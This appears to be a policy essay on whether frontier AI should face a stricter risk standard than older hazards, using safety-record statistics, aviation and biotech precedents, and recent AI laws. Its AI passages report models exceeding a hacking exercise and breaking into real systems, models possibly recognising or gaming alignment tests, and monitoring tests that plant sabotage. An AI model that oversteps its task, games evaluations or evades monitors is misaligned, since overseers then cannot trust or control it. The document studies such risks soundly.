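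Suppose a familiar technology has a known 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. A new one is probably far safer. There is a 99 percent chance that its yearly risk is 1 in a million, and a 1 percent chance that it has a hidden flaw that makes the risk 1 in 100. Its average risk in the first year is almost the same as the familiar technology's:

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

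The two estimates then diverge. A flawed technology has only a 0.7 percent chance of going 500 years without a catastrophe, while a sound one almost certainly would. After 500 years without a catastrophe, the chance that the new technology is flawed has therefore fallen from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 15,000.

| Years without a catastrophe | Familiar technology, yearly risk | New technology, estimated yearly risk |
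|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 in a million | 101 in a million |
| 100 | 100 in a million | 38 in a million |
| 200 | 100 in a million | 15 in a million |
| 500 | 100 in a million | 1.7 in a million |

Over the 500 years, the familiar technology has a 4.9 percent chance of causing at least one catastrophe, and the new one has a 1.0 percent chance. A regulator who banned the new technology because its risk was uncertain, and kept the familiar one, would accept nearly five times the risk of catastrophe. Uncertainty alone is therefore no reason for strictness, which supports premise 3. But the new technology's advantage takes a long time to appear. Over the first 20 years, the chance is 0.20 percent for the familiar technology and 0.18 percent for the new one.

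Much depends on whether people would survive the first failure. If a catastrophe kills 1,000 people and nobody reacts to it, each technology kills about 50 people on average over the 500 years. But one catastrophe in the first year would raise the chance that the new technology is flawed from 1 percent to 99 percent, and people would presumably withdraw it. Withdrawing it after the first catastrophe cuts its average toll to about 10. If the catastrophe kills everyone, nobody can withdraw the technology afterward. The new technology is still the better of the two, but a regulator cannot control its risk by trying it and watching what happens, so the evidence has to come from tests or from failures too small to do lasting damage.

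A record of avoiding extinction is also hard to interpret, because if extinction had happened, nobody would be here to observe it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this leads people to underestimate extinction risks, although philosophers disagree about how to correct for it.

The example also assumes that the regulator has thought of every way the technology could fail. Without such assumptions, 500 clean years only give an upper bound of 3/500, or 0.6 percent a year. The estimate of 1.7 in a million is thousands of times lower because it allows for only two possible risk levels. Suppose there is also a 1 percent chance that the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000. After 500 clean years the estimate is then 7.8 in a million, more than four times as high, because a flaw of that size could easily stay hidden for 500 years.

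Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg also point out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that the calculation behind a risk estimate can be wrong. If a risk is estimated at one in a million, but one such calculation in 1,000 leaves out something important and the risk in those cases is 1 in 100, the possibility of a mistake adds 10 in a million to the risk, ten times the original estimate.

Missed failure modes are a better reason for strictness than uncertainty, because they raise the average risk rather than just widening the range of possible risks. They would have to raise it considerably to change the choice in the example, where the new technology is as dangerous as the familiar one over 500 years only if its chance of being flawed is about 5 percent.

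### When the worst cases dominate

Catastrophes vary in size, although this report has so far treated their size as fixed. If the distribution of sizes has a *fat tail*, extreme outcomes are likely enough to dominate the average.

Suppose disasters that kill 1,000 people happen once a century on average, and larger ones kill 10,000, 100,000 and so on up to a billion. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes a disaster 100 times rarer, the average toll is about 11 deaths a year, nine-tenths of them from the smallest disasters. If each tenfold increase makes a disaster only five times rarer, the average toll is 1,270 deaths a year. Half of those come from the billion-death disaster, which happens about once in 1.6 million years.

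A regulator could hardly distinguish these two cases from a century of experience. The chance of seeing no disaster larger than the smallest kind is 99 percent in the first case and 78 percent in the second. A regulator who estimated the average toll from the record would probably get about 10 deaths a year in both.

The economist Martin Weitzman gave the best-known argument for strictness about fat tails in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). In his model, a society has to estimate from limited data how widely the damage from warming could vary. Even if the damage follows a thin-tailed bell curve, uncertainty about the curve's width gives the society's forecast a fat tail. Weitzman also assumed that the harm from each further loss grows without limit as people's consumption approaches zero. The expected loss is then infinite, and people should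 give up almost everything to avoid the risk. He called this result the dismal theorem.

William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough, a loss of all consumption is infinitely bad, and people cannot notice the danger and change course in time. Robert Pindyck added in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that once losses have an upper limit, a thin-tailed risk can justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one. The theorem would also imply that people should give up almost everything to avoid each of several catastrophes, which they cannot do.

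The critics are right that nobody should act on an infinite estimate. Weitzman accepted that assuming a limit on losses makes the estimate finite, but he correctly pointed out that it then depends heavily on where the limit is. If a technology could kill everyone, estimates of its expected harm will depend mostly on a probability that nobody can measure from a safety record.

Fat tails partly justify an age-based rule. Old hazards such as wars and pandemics also have them, so a fat tail alone is as much a reason for strictness about old hazards as about new ones. But the tail in Weitzman's model is fat because data are scarce, and it gets thinner as data accumulate. A standard based on that kind of tail should relax over time.

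### Gene splicing in laboratories and fields

Biologists first moved genes between organisms by splicing DNA in 1973. The following year a group of leading researchers asked their colleagues to hold off on the riskiest experiments, because bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus or a toxin might infect people. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for the research it funded. The guidelines banned some experiments, such as cloning the genes for potent toxins, and assigned the rest to four levels of containment. The strictest level required airlocks and showers. For many experiments, researchers also had to use weakened strains of bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory.

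In 1977 a meeting of infectious-disease experts concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a germ that could cause an epidemic, even by accident. NIH researchers tested the danger directly by putting the complete DNA of a mouse tumour virus into such bacteria, then feeding the bacteria to mice or injecting them. The mice were not infected. The NIH relaxed its gene-splicing guidelines in 1978 and several times afterwards, and by the early 1980s most gene-splicing experiments were exempt.

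The NIH could relax its rules quickly because researchers had made the feared outcome as likely as they could, inside a sealed laboratory, and it still didn't happen. A deliberate test of this kind can provide far more evidence of safety than years of ordinary use. Two or three years without incident could not have shown that an epidemic was a one-in-a-million event.

Rules for gene-spliced crops did not relax in the same way, although scientific reviews of the method were reassuring. Europe stopped approving new gene-spliced crops in 1999 while it prepared stricter rules, according to a Hoover Institution article that argues strongly for lighter ones. One likely reason for the difference is that the NIH wrote its own guidelines and could amend them, while European approvals depended on governments whose voters distrusted the crops. A plan to relax a rule with evidence is more credible if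 the rule specifies in advance how much evidence is enough and of what kind.

### Twin-engine aircraft over oceans

The rules for twin-engine airliners stated in advance the evidence needed to relax them. From 1953, American rules kept these aircraft within 60 minutes of an airport, flying on one engine. Piston engines failed fairly often, and an aircraft that lost one over an ocean had to reach land before it lost the other. Jet engines proved much more reliable, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to allow 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988.

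Each extension depended on how often pilots had to shut down that type of engine in flight. For the 120-minute limit, the target was about 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, and for the 180-minute limit it was 0.02, or one in 50,000 engine-hours. Airlines also had to show they could maintain the aircraft properly, and normally had to fly under the 120-minute limit for a year before moving to 180.

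If each engine shuts down once in 50,000 hours on average, a twin-engine aircraft has a 1 in 2,500 chance of losing an engine on a ten-hour flight. If the nearest airport is then three hours away, the chance of losing the other engine on the way is about 1 in 17,000, so the chance of losing both is about 1 in 42 million per flight. By the 3/n rule, showing this directly would take about 125 million flights without a double failure. Showing that the shutdown rate of individual engines is low enough takes only 150,000 engine-hours without a shutdown, which 100 aircraft can fly in about three months.

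The method works because single engine failures are common enough to count and rarely fatal, and because a double failure is usually two single failures on the same flight. But it depends on the failures being independent. In 2008 both engines of a British Airways Boeing 777 lost thrust within seconds of each other on the approach to Heathrow, because ice had blocked the fuel supply to each. Nobody died, and engineers redesigned the part where the ice had collected. They would not have found the problem from the shutdown rates of individual engines.

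The 777 also benefited from the record of older aircraft. The FAA let it fly up to 180 minutes from an airport as soon as it entered passenger service in 1995. Boeing had studied what caused engine shutdowns on earlier aircraft, designed against those causes, and flown a test aircraft through about 1,000 simulated airline flights.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA made the opposite mistake with the Space Shuttle, which flew its first 24 missions without losing a crew. On the 25th, on 28 January 1986, a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed and the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing all seven crew members. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer to one in 100. By the 3/n rule, 24 flights without a loss show only that the chance is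 probably below about 12 percent.

The record already included several flights on which hot gas had damaged the seals. Managers took the safe return of those flights as evidence of a margin of safety, when the damage was evidence that the seals did not work as designed. This launch was also colder than any before it, at about 2 °C compared with about 12 °C for the previous coldest, and cold rubber seals a gap more slowly.

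A later NASA analysis put the risk on those early flights at roughly one in ten. At that rate, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is about 8 percent, so NASA had been lucky. It then flew 87 more missions without losing a crew, until Columbia broke apart in 2003 because of another fault that had appeared on earlier flights without destroying the shuttle.

### Does an AI model inherit the record of earlier models?

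An airliner stays in service for decades with few changes, while AI companies replace their best models within months. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that operators learn most from experience when systems are stable and standardised, and that a major innovation makes them ignorant again because it changes several interacting sources of risk at once.

In the two-hazard example, suppose a new version replaces the new technology every year, and each version has its own 1 percent chance of a hidden flaw. A clean year with one version is then no evidence that the next is safe. The risk stays at about 1 in 10,000 a year however long the record gets, and the chance of a catastrophe over 500 years is 4.9 percent, the same as for the familiar technology.

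AI models are probably somewhere between these extremes, because a company trains each one in much the same way as the last. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on this continuity to argue that experience with the company's earlier models makes severe hidden *misalignment* unlikely in its newer ones. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report also lists as a limitation that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger.

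METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, examined this part of Anthropic's case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly brief. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

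A safety record that depends on limited capability is a poor guide to the safety of more capable models. In the two-hazard example, clean years count as evidence because a flawed technology would probably have failed by then. But a model that can't cause a catastrophe will have a clean record whatever its aims are. The argument from limited capability also holds only until models become more capable. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

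Developers might learn more from smaller failures, as the FAA did from engine shutdowns, and AI models have had plenty. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without its usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether training had improved or the newer models could recognise that they were being tested. If the models could recognise the test, their better results are weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

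AI failures are also hard to count reliably. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, and in July it reported three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Three cases in 141,000 is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million, mainly because most of the added transcripts came from situations where a break-in was much less likely. Neither rate predicts what a future model will do with more freedom.

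AI also differs from aircraft in how well people understand the path to disaster. Engineers know that two single-engine failures can add up to a crash, but nobody knows whether an AI catastrophe would grow out of the kinds of misbehaviour that researchers now catch or come from a model that behaves well until it can cause one. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that the risk is hard to bound with confidence even for the next few months. Training may also have taught models to do well on the companies' alignment tests without making them safer.

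A short record can therefore justify a novelty premium for AI, but the premium should depend on the age of the model and its training methods. Chatbots have been on sale for four years, but that is weak evidence about a system with new abilities. A small update to a well-studied model deserves a much smaller premium.

### Limits that rise in stages

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a risk tolerance for AI that would relax in stages. In *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and a company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They argue that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

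The proposal needs a measure of capability that every company can use. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, suggested *perplexity* in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

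Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three problems with using loss as a limit. Loss reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It does not measure what the model gains from reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Companies can also shift the number by changing how they train or test a model. Finally, a cap on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

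His figures support the first objection. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored lower, 137 against 149. A limit between those two losses would have stopped the less capable model and allowed the more capable one. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

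A large advantage of staged limits over a numerical tolerance for catastrophe is that nobody has to prove a one-in-a-million probability. The FAA avoided the same problem by measuring engine shutdowns. It also had a limit on distance, a failure rate that an airline had to achieve before flying further, and the authority to refuse. Perplexity corresponds only to the distance. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education researcher Stephen Downes concludes in *People must remain in control of the future* that the proposal amounts to having no limits. This fairly describes the current text, though OpenAI presents it as a starting point for shared standards.

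Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. The company has also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Fourteen days without a failure provide very little evidence of safety, since they are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 20 percent a day. The wait is useful only if researchers spend it on tests that could reveal a problem.

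Researchers could use that time to test monitoring, for example by planting 3,000 examples of sabotage among a model's ordinary work and checking whether the monitoring system catches them. If it caught all of them, the 3/n rule would put its miss rate below one in 1,000. Companies could repeat the test for every new model, and a regulator could require a lower miss rate for each step up in capability, much as the FAA required fewer shutdowns for longer flights. But the result would mean little if real sabotage by a capable model were harder to detect than the planted examples.

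## Whether AI is held to a stricter standard than older hazards

Premise 4 is right only if frontier AI faces a stricter standard than some older hazard that is at least as dangerous. Some proposed limits on AI are far stricter than anything a coal plant has to meet, but no legislature has enacted one, and the AI companies' own safety policies don't contain one.

### Proposed limits

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Stuart Russell supposes that people accept a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year. Because extinction is much worse, he puts the acceptable chance of that at between one in 100 million and one in a billion. A podcast summary on Shortform also gives one in 100 million, as an annual limit.

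Russell concludes that today's AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow, which implies a current risk of about one in 1,000. The executives' estimates are similar or higher. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, which is about one in 1,000 a year if spread over a century, or one in 100 a year if spread over a decade.

It isn't obvious why the limit for extinction should be only 10 to 100 times stricter than the one for a meltdown. If a meltdown killed 10,000 people, a limit of one in ten million a year would allow an average of one death every 1,000 years. For an event that kills 8 billion people, the same average would require a limit of about one in eight trillion a year, so Russell's limit is lenient by the standard of nuclear power. It is strict compared with coal, though, because it allows the whole AI industry an average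 of 8 to 80 deaths a year, while a single large coal plant kills about 215 a year at the German rate.

Other limits differ even more. The comparison with nuclear waste in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* leads to a limit far below one in 10<sup>15</sup> a year, at least a million times stricter than Russell's. Gan's model of AI development uses a ceiling of roughly 1 percent a month for permanently losing control, more than ten million times looser than one in 100 million a year. This ceiling is an assumption for exploring the model, not a recommendation. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

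Many supporters of numerical limits don't want decisions to rest on them alone. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend that companies state how much risk they would accept, for example by capping how far a model may raise the chance of a cyberattack that does a given amount of damage. But they consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable for a strict rule, so they would mainly use the limit to work out a *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which the company must add safeguards. A company might estimate how skilled in biology a model would have to be to push the risk of a terrorist getting a biological weapon past the limit, then test for that skill.

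Koessler and colleagues also list reasons for caution about numerical limits. A limit gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates, and someone has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide that. Russell agrees at least that it is a job for governments, and told NDTV that they should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. He and Koessler's group differ on the burden of proof. Under Russell's proposal, a developer who can't estimate the risk can't go ahead, whereas under theirs the developer falls back on tests of what the model can do.

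### Laws in Europe, California and New York

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for models above a certain size. These companies must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents, but they don't need a licence.

A company can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice. As *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. The code also requires them to write down criteria for acceptable risk and to go ahead only if a model meets them. These criteria are a real risk tolerance, but each company sets its own and can state them in words rather than numbers.

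Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This system is closer to standard setting than to screening, because a company can release a model without waiting for approval. But the Commission is in a better position than OSHA was when it regulated benzene, because the law requires companies to produce much of the evidence.

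California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their frameworks, including how they handle models that only their own staff use, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises less in its framework therefore runs less risk of a fine.

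New York's legislature came closer to setting a risk tolerance. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that removed this ban and brought the act closer to California's law. The final version, which takes effect in January 2027, mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours.

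### American federal practice since June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, telling officials to design a voluntary scheme. Under the scheme, developers would give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of their hacking ability. The order says that this part of it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

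Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody. According to press reports, another company had warned officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards that would let users discover unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

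On 26 June, the department exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the department had dropped the requirement for both models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands as the reason for the withdrawal (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

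OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model on 26 June only to a small group of partners, whose names it had given to officials. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a wider launch.

In Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the result is a licensing system in all but name. He says no single step created it, but companies will treat a "voluntary" request as mandatory after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with different politics, reaches much the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026). However, Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order itself as stopping short of licensing and warns of gaps in coverage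 if major developers decline to take part.

The scheme's exact requirements are not public. The White House finalised it in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that even the list of models it covers was unclear. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that officials planned to exempt lower-cost open models.

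I think "de facto licensing" is a fair description of what happened to Fable and GPT-5.6, because both finished products waited for officials to agree to their release. But the screening is odd because an AI company has no public standard to meet, whereas a company applying for a drug licence knows it has to show that the drug is safe and effective. The order's test also concerns hacking and doesn't require a developer to show that a model won't escape human control, so uncertainty about that danger doesn't delay a release.

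The delays have been short by the standards of older industries. Anthropic's models were under the licence requirement for 18 days, and OpenAI waited 12 days for clearance. The average permit for a new coal boiler took 496 days. But an AI model may lose much of its commercial value in a few months, so a week's delay costs its maker more than it costs a power company.

### What companies say they will tolerate

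Companies could hold themselves to a stricter standard than the law does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The overall scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. Nine of the twelve companies scored below 10 percent on defining a risk tolerance, while Meta scored 22 percent, OpenAI 16 and xAI 13.

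Several of the frameworks define how bad an outcome must be to count as severe, but none sets a maximum probability for it. An aviation rule written this way would define a crash without limiting how often crashes may happen. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, and it has no equivalent threshold for loss of control. Google DeepMind expressly declines to set criteria for accepting the risk of misalignment, because it considers its thresholds for that risk exploratory.

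The researchers scored documents, so a company that is more careful in practice than on paper would be rated poorly. They work for SaferAI, which had helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its framework. Neither point much affects the finding about tolerances, since anyone can check whether a framework contains a probability.

Many companies instead judge *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to some baseline. Under its framework, for instance, Anthropic considers whether a model could give people dangerous help well beyond what other available tools provide. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies use several different baselines, including human performance, a competitor's models and their own previous model. If the baseline moves with each release, total risk can grow even though every model passes the test. After ten releases, each 10 percent riskier than the one before, the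 risk would be 2.6 times as high as at the start.

A company that measures a new AI model against models already on sale shows nearly the reverse of new-risk bias, because it uses the old risk as its benchmark, as Huber recommended.

The changes in 2026 have not set a numerical limit on risk. In February Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped a pledge not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It now publishes risk reports that describe the risk in words such as "low". In November OpenAI proposed limits that rise in stages, but it has not yet given a figure for them.

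### The claim that AI is singled out

The law professor Gregory Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that lawmakers overreact to new technology. He describes a cycle in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then regulate it, and traces it from the printing press through magazines and elevators to ChatGPT. In his view, the law on injuries, contracts and fraud already covers most of the harm AI causes. If a chatbot defames somebody or a company uses a deepfake to cheat its customers, a court can apply rules that predate computers. Special rules for AI would then single out the tool for conduct that is already illegal, and they may be obsolete by the time agencies have written them.

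Dickinson cites a count of more than 150 AI bills introduced in a single two-year Congress as evidence of the urge to legislate. Almost none of them became law, which fits Wansley's account of neglected new hazards at least as well as it fits a rush to regulate.

General law also covers aircraft and medicines. Passengers can sue airlines and patients can sue drug companies, but governments also require advance approval because they don't want to wait for injuries. So the fact that AI companies can be sued doesn't show that a special rule for AI would be unusually harsh. General law is also weakest against the harms that a strict risk tolerance for AI is meant to prevent. A court can make a company pay for a defamatory answer, but it can't collect more than the company is worth after a disaster, and the disaster could kill everyone who might have sued.

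The June letter to Anthropic is better evidence that officials sometimes treat AI more harshly than similar products. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. It then treated access to Fable and Mythos as an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department didn't already have it. A customer has sued, arguing that the department exceeded its authority.

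But newness doesn't seem to have been the reason. The models' reported ability to find and exploit software flaws would justify some concern even if people had used such models for decades. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests the motive may have been the administration's almost year-long feud with Anthropic over military uses of its models. If that is right, officials singled out one company. Neither explanation supports premise 4.

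In the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, the center's Kristian Stout praised the executive order for not treating every model as if it needed a "federal permission slip", but warned that secret tests and federal decisions could become a gate that slows innovation. The events of June and July partly supported his warning.

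### The claim that AI is under-regulated

Others think consistency calls for stricter rules on AI. Max Tegmark, a physicist and head of the Future of Life Institute, said in December 2025 that American AI companies were less regulated than restaurants. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports a similar charge by Russell. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* points out that even the US military sets thresholds for acceptable risk in its own systems.

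Whether they are right depends on the product one picks.

| Product | Permission needed before sale? | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| New drug (US) | Yes | That it is safe and effective |
| New food additive (US) | Yes | Reasonable certainty of no harm |
| New airliner (US) | Yes | Catastrophic failures no more than once in a billion flight-hours |
| New car (US) | No | The maker certifies that it meets federal safety standards |
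| New food ingredient declared GRAS (US) | No | Nothing to the FDA, under the current rules |
| Frontier AI model (EU) | No | That it has assessed the risks and met its own criteria |
| Frontier AI model (California) | No | A published framework and safety information |
| Frontier AI model (US federal practice) | Sometimes, in effect | Unpublished, mainly about hacking |

Frontier AI clearly faces weaker rules than drugs, food additives and airliners. Cars are a closer comparison because carmakers don't need advance approval either, but they have to meet detailed government standards, while AI companies mostly have to meet standards they wrote themselves. Food rules aren't always stricter than AI rules. A company that concludes a new ingredient is safe can sell it without telling anyone, while a large AI developer in California has to publish its safety practices.

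The Boeing comparison also depends on one in ten being a reasonable estimate. Aviation engineers work from measured failure rates, while the figures for AI catastrophe are personal judgements that vary enormously. A sceptic can fairly say that nobody should ground an airliner because of a guess. But screening doesn't require the regulator to prove the guess right, and Boeing wouldn't get permission to carry passengers if it couldn't rule out a one in ten chance of disaster.

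Russell told NDTV that the head of one AI company had described a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. American drug law followed roughly that pattern after the poisonings of 1937. If AI does too, governments will regulate it lightly while it is new and tighten the rules once it has hurt people.

So the current rules on catastrophe contain little that the new-risk objection could justify relaxing. The objection applies mainly to proposals such as Russell's, which would hold AI to a stricter standard than governments apply to coal. A more modest way to raise the standard for AI would be to give the government legal power to stop an unsafe release. Anthropic supports such a power, according to Transformer, and the Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary version with compulsory disclosure and court review. Congress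 would still have to decide whether the government must show that a model is dangerous or the developer must show that it is safe.

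## Whether frontier AI is a new source of old hazards or a new kind of hazard

The precedents of coal plants and food additives fit AI best if it is only a new source of old hazards. If AI gives criminals a faster way to commit familiar crimes, ignorance is a weak reason for strictness. If AI also displaces something worse, strictness may lead to more deaths. But if AI brings a danger that nobody has experienced, people may want to treat it strictly for reasons other than its newness.

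### Four tests

Four questions help to tell a new source from a new kind of hazard.

1. Do people already know how it causes harm?
2. Do existing defences work against it?
3. Does past experience limit how bad the worst case could be?
4. Does it replace a more dangerous old hazard?

For a new coal plant, all four answers are yes. Doctors know what the smoke does, scrubbers remove most of the sulphur, a century of burning coal shows roughly how many people a plant can kill, and the new plant can replace a dirtier one. When the first nuclear plants opened, nobody had seen a serious accident at one or knew how well the defences would work, but nuclear power could still replace coal. Whether a hazard is new or familiar therefore doesn't determine whether it is a good substitute for an old one.

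Whether frontier AI is a new source of old hazards or a new kind of hazard depends on the risk. Koessler and colleagues distinguish risks that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, from risks that it creates, such as AI systems that escape human control. AI help with biological weapons falls somewhere between the two.

| | AI-assisted cyberattacks | AI help with biological weapons | Loss of control over AI |
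|---|---|---|---|
| Known way of causing harm? | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
| Do existing defences work? | Partly, but they may be too slow | Partly, but AI removes an important one | Unknown if the AI can deceive people |
| Does experience limit the worst case? | Roughly | No | No |
| Does it replace something worse? | Only if defenders benefit more than attackers | No, though related abilities could reduce disease | Not directly |

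### AI-assisted cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) treats AI as a new source of an old hazard. It estimates how much risk a type of attack poses without AI, then how much AI would add. Its scenarios include phishing (tricking people with fake messages), stealing data with passwords bought from other criminals, and locking a small company's files until it pays a ransom. It breaks the attacks into steps using an existing catalogue of hackers' techniques. This works only because AI-assisted attackers go through much the same steps as other attackers.

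A familiar hazard can still grow quickly. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year and 5 percent succeed, for 50 successful attacks. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, there are 200 successful attacks.

Many existing defences, such as backups and software updates, also work against AI-assisted attacks, but they depend partly on attackers being slow. A company that installs updates once a month is much less safe if attackers need hours instead of weeks to exploit a new flaw. Past attacks also give only a rough idea of the worst case. The White House put the damage from NotPetya, a malicious program that spread around the world in 2017, at more than $10 billion, and an attacker who could exploit many unknown flaws at once might do more.

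Cybersecurity is also where AI comes closest to replacing an old hazard. A model that finds software flaws can help defenders fix them, so a rule that kept the model from defenders would leave those flaws in place. But the same model helps attackers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that publishing a model's weights lowers overall risk only if defenders adapt faster than attackers gain access to its growing abilities. They describe how the developer of GLM-5.3 first let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives defenders a head start, so a strict rule on general release could still let them fix some old flaws.

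### AI help with biological weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which nearly match the distinction between new sources and new hazards. The first covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of these weapons. The second covers new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, and a model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds.

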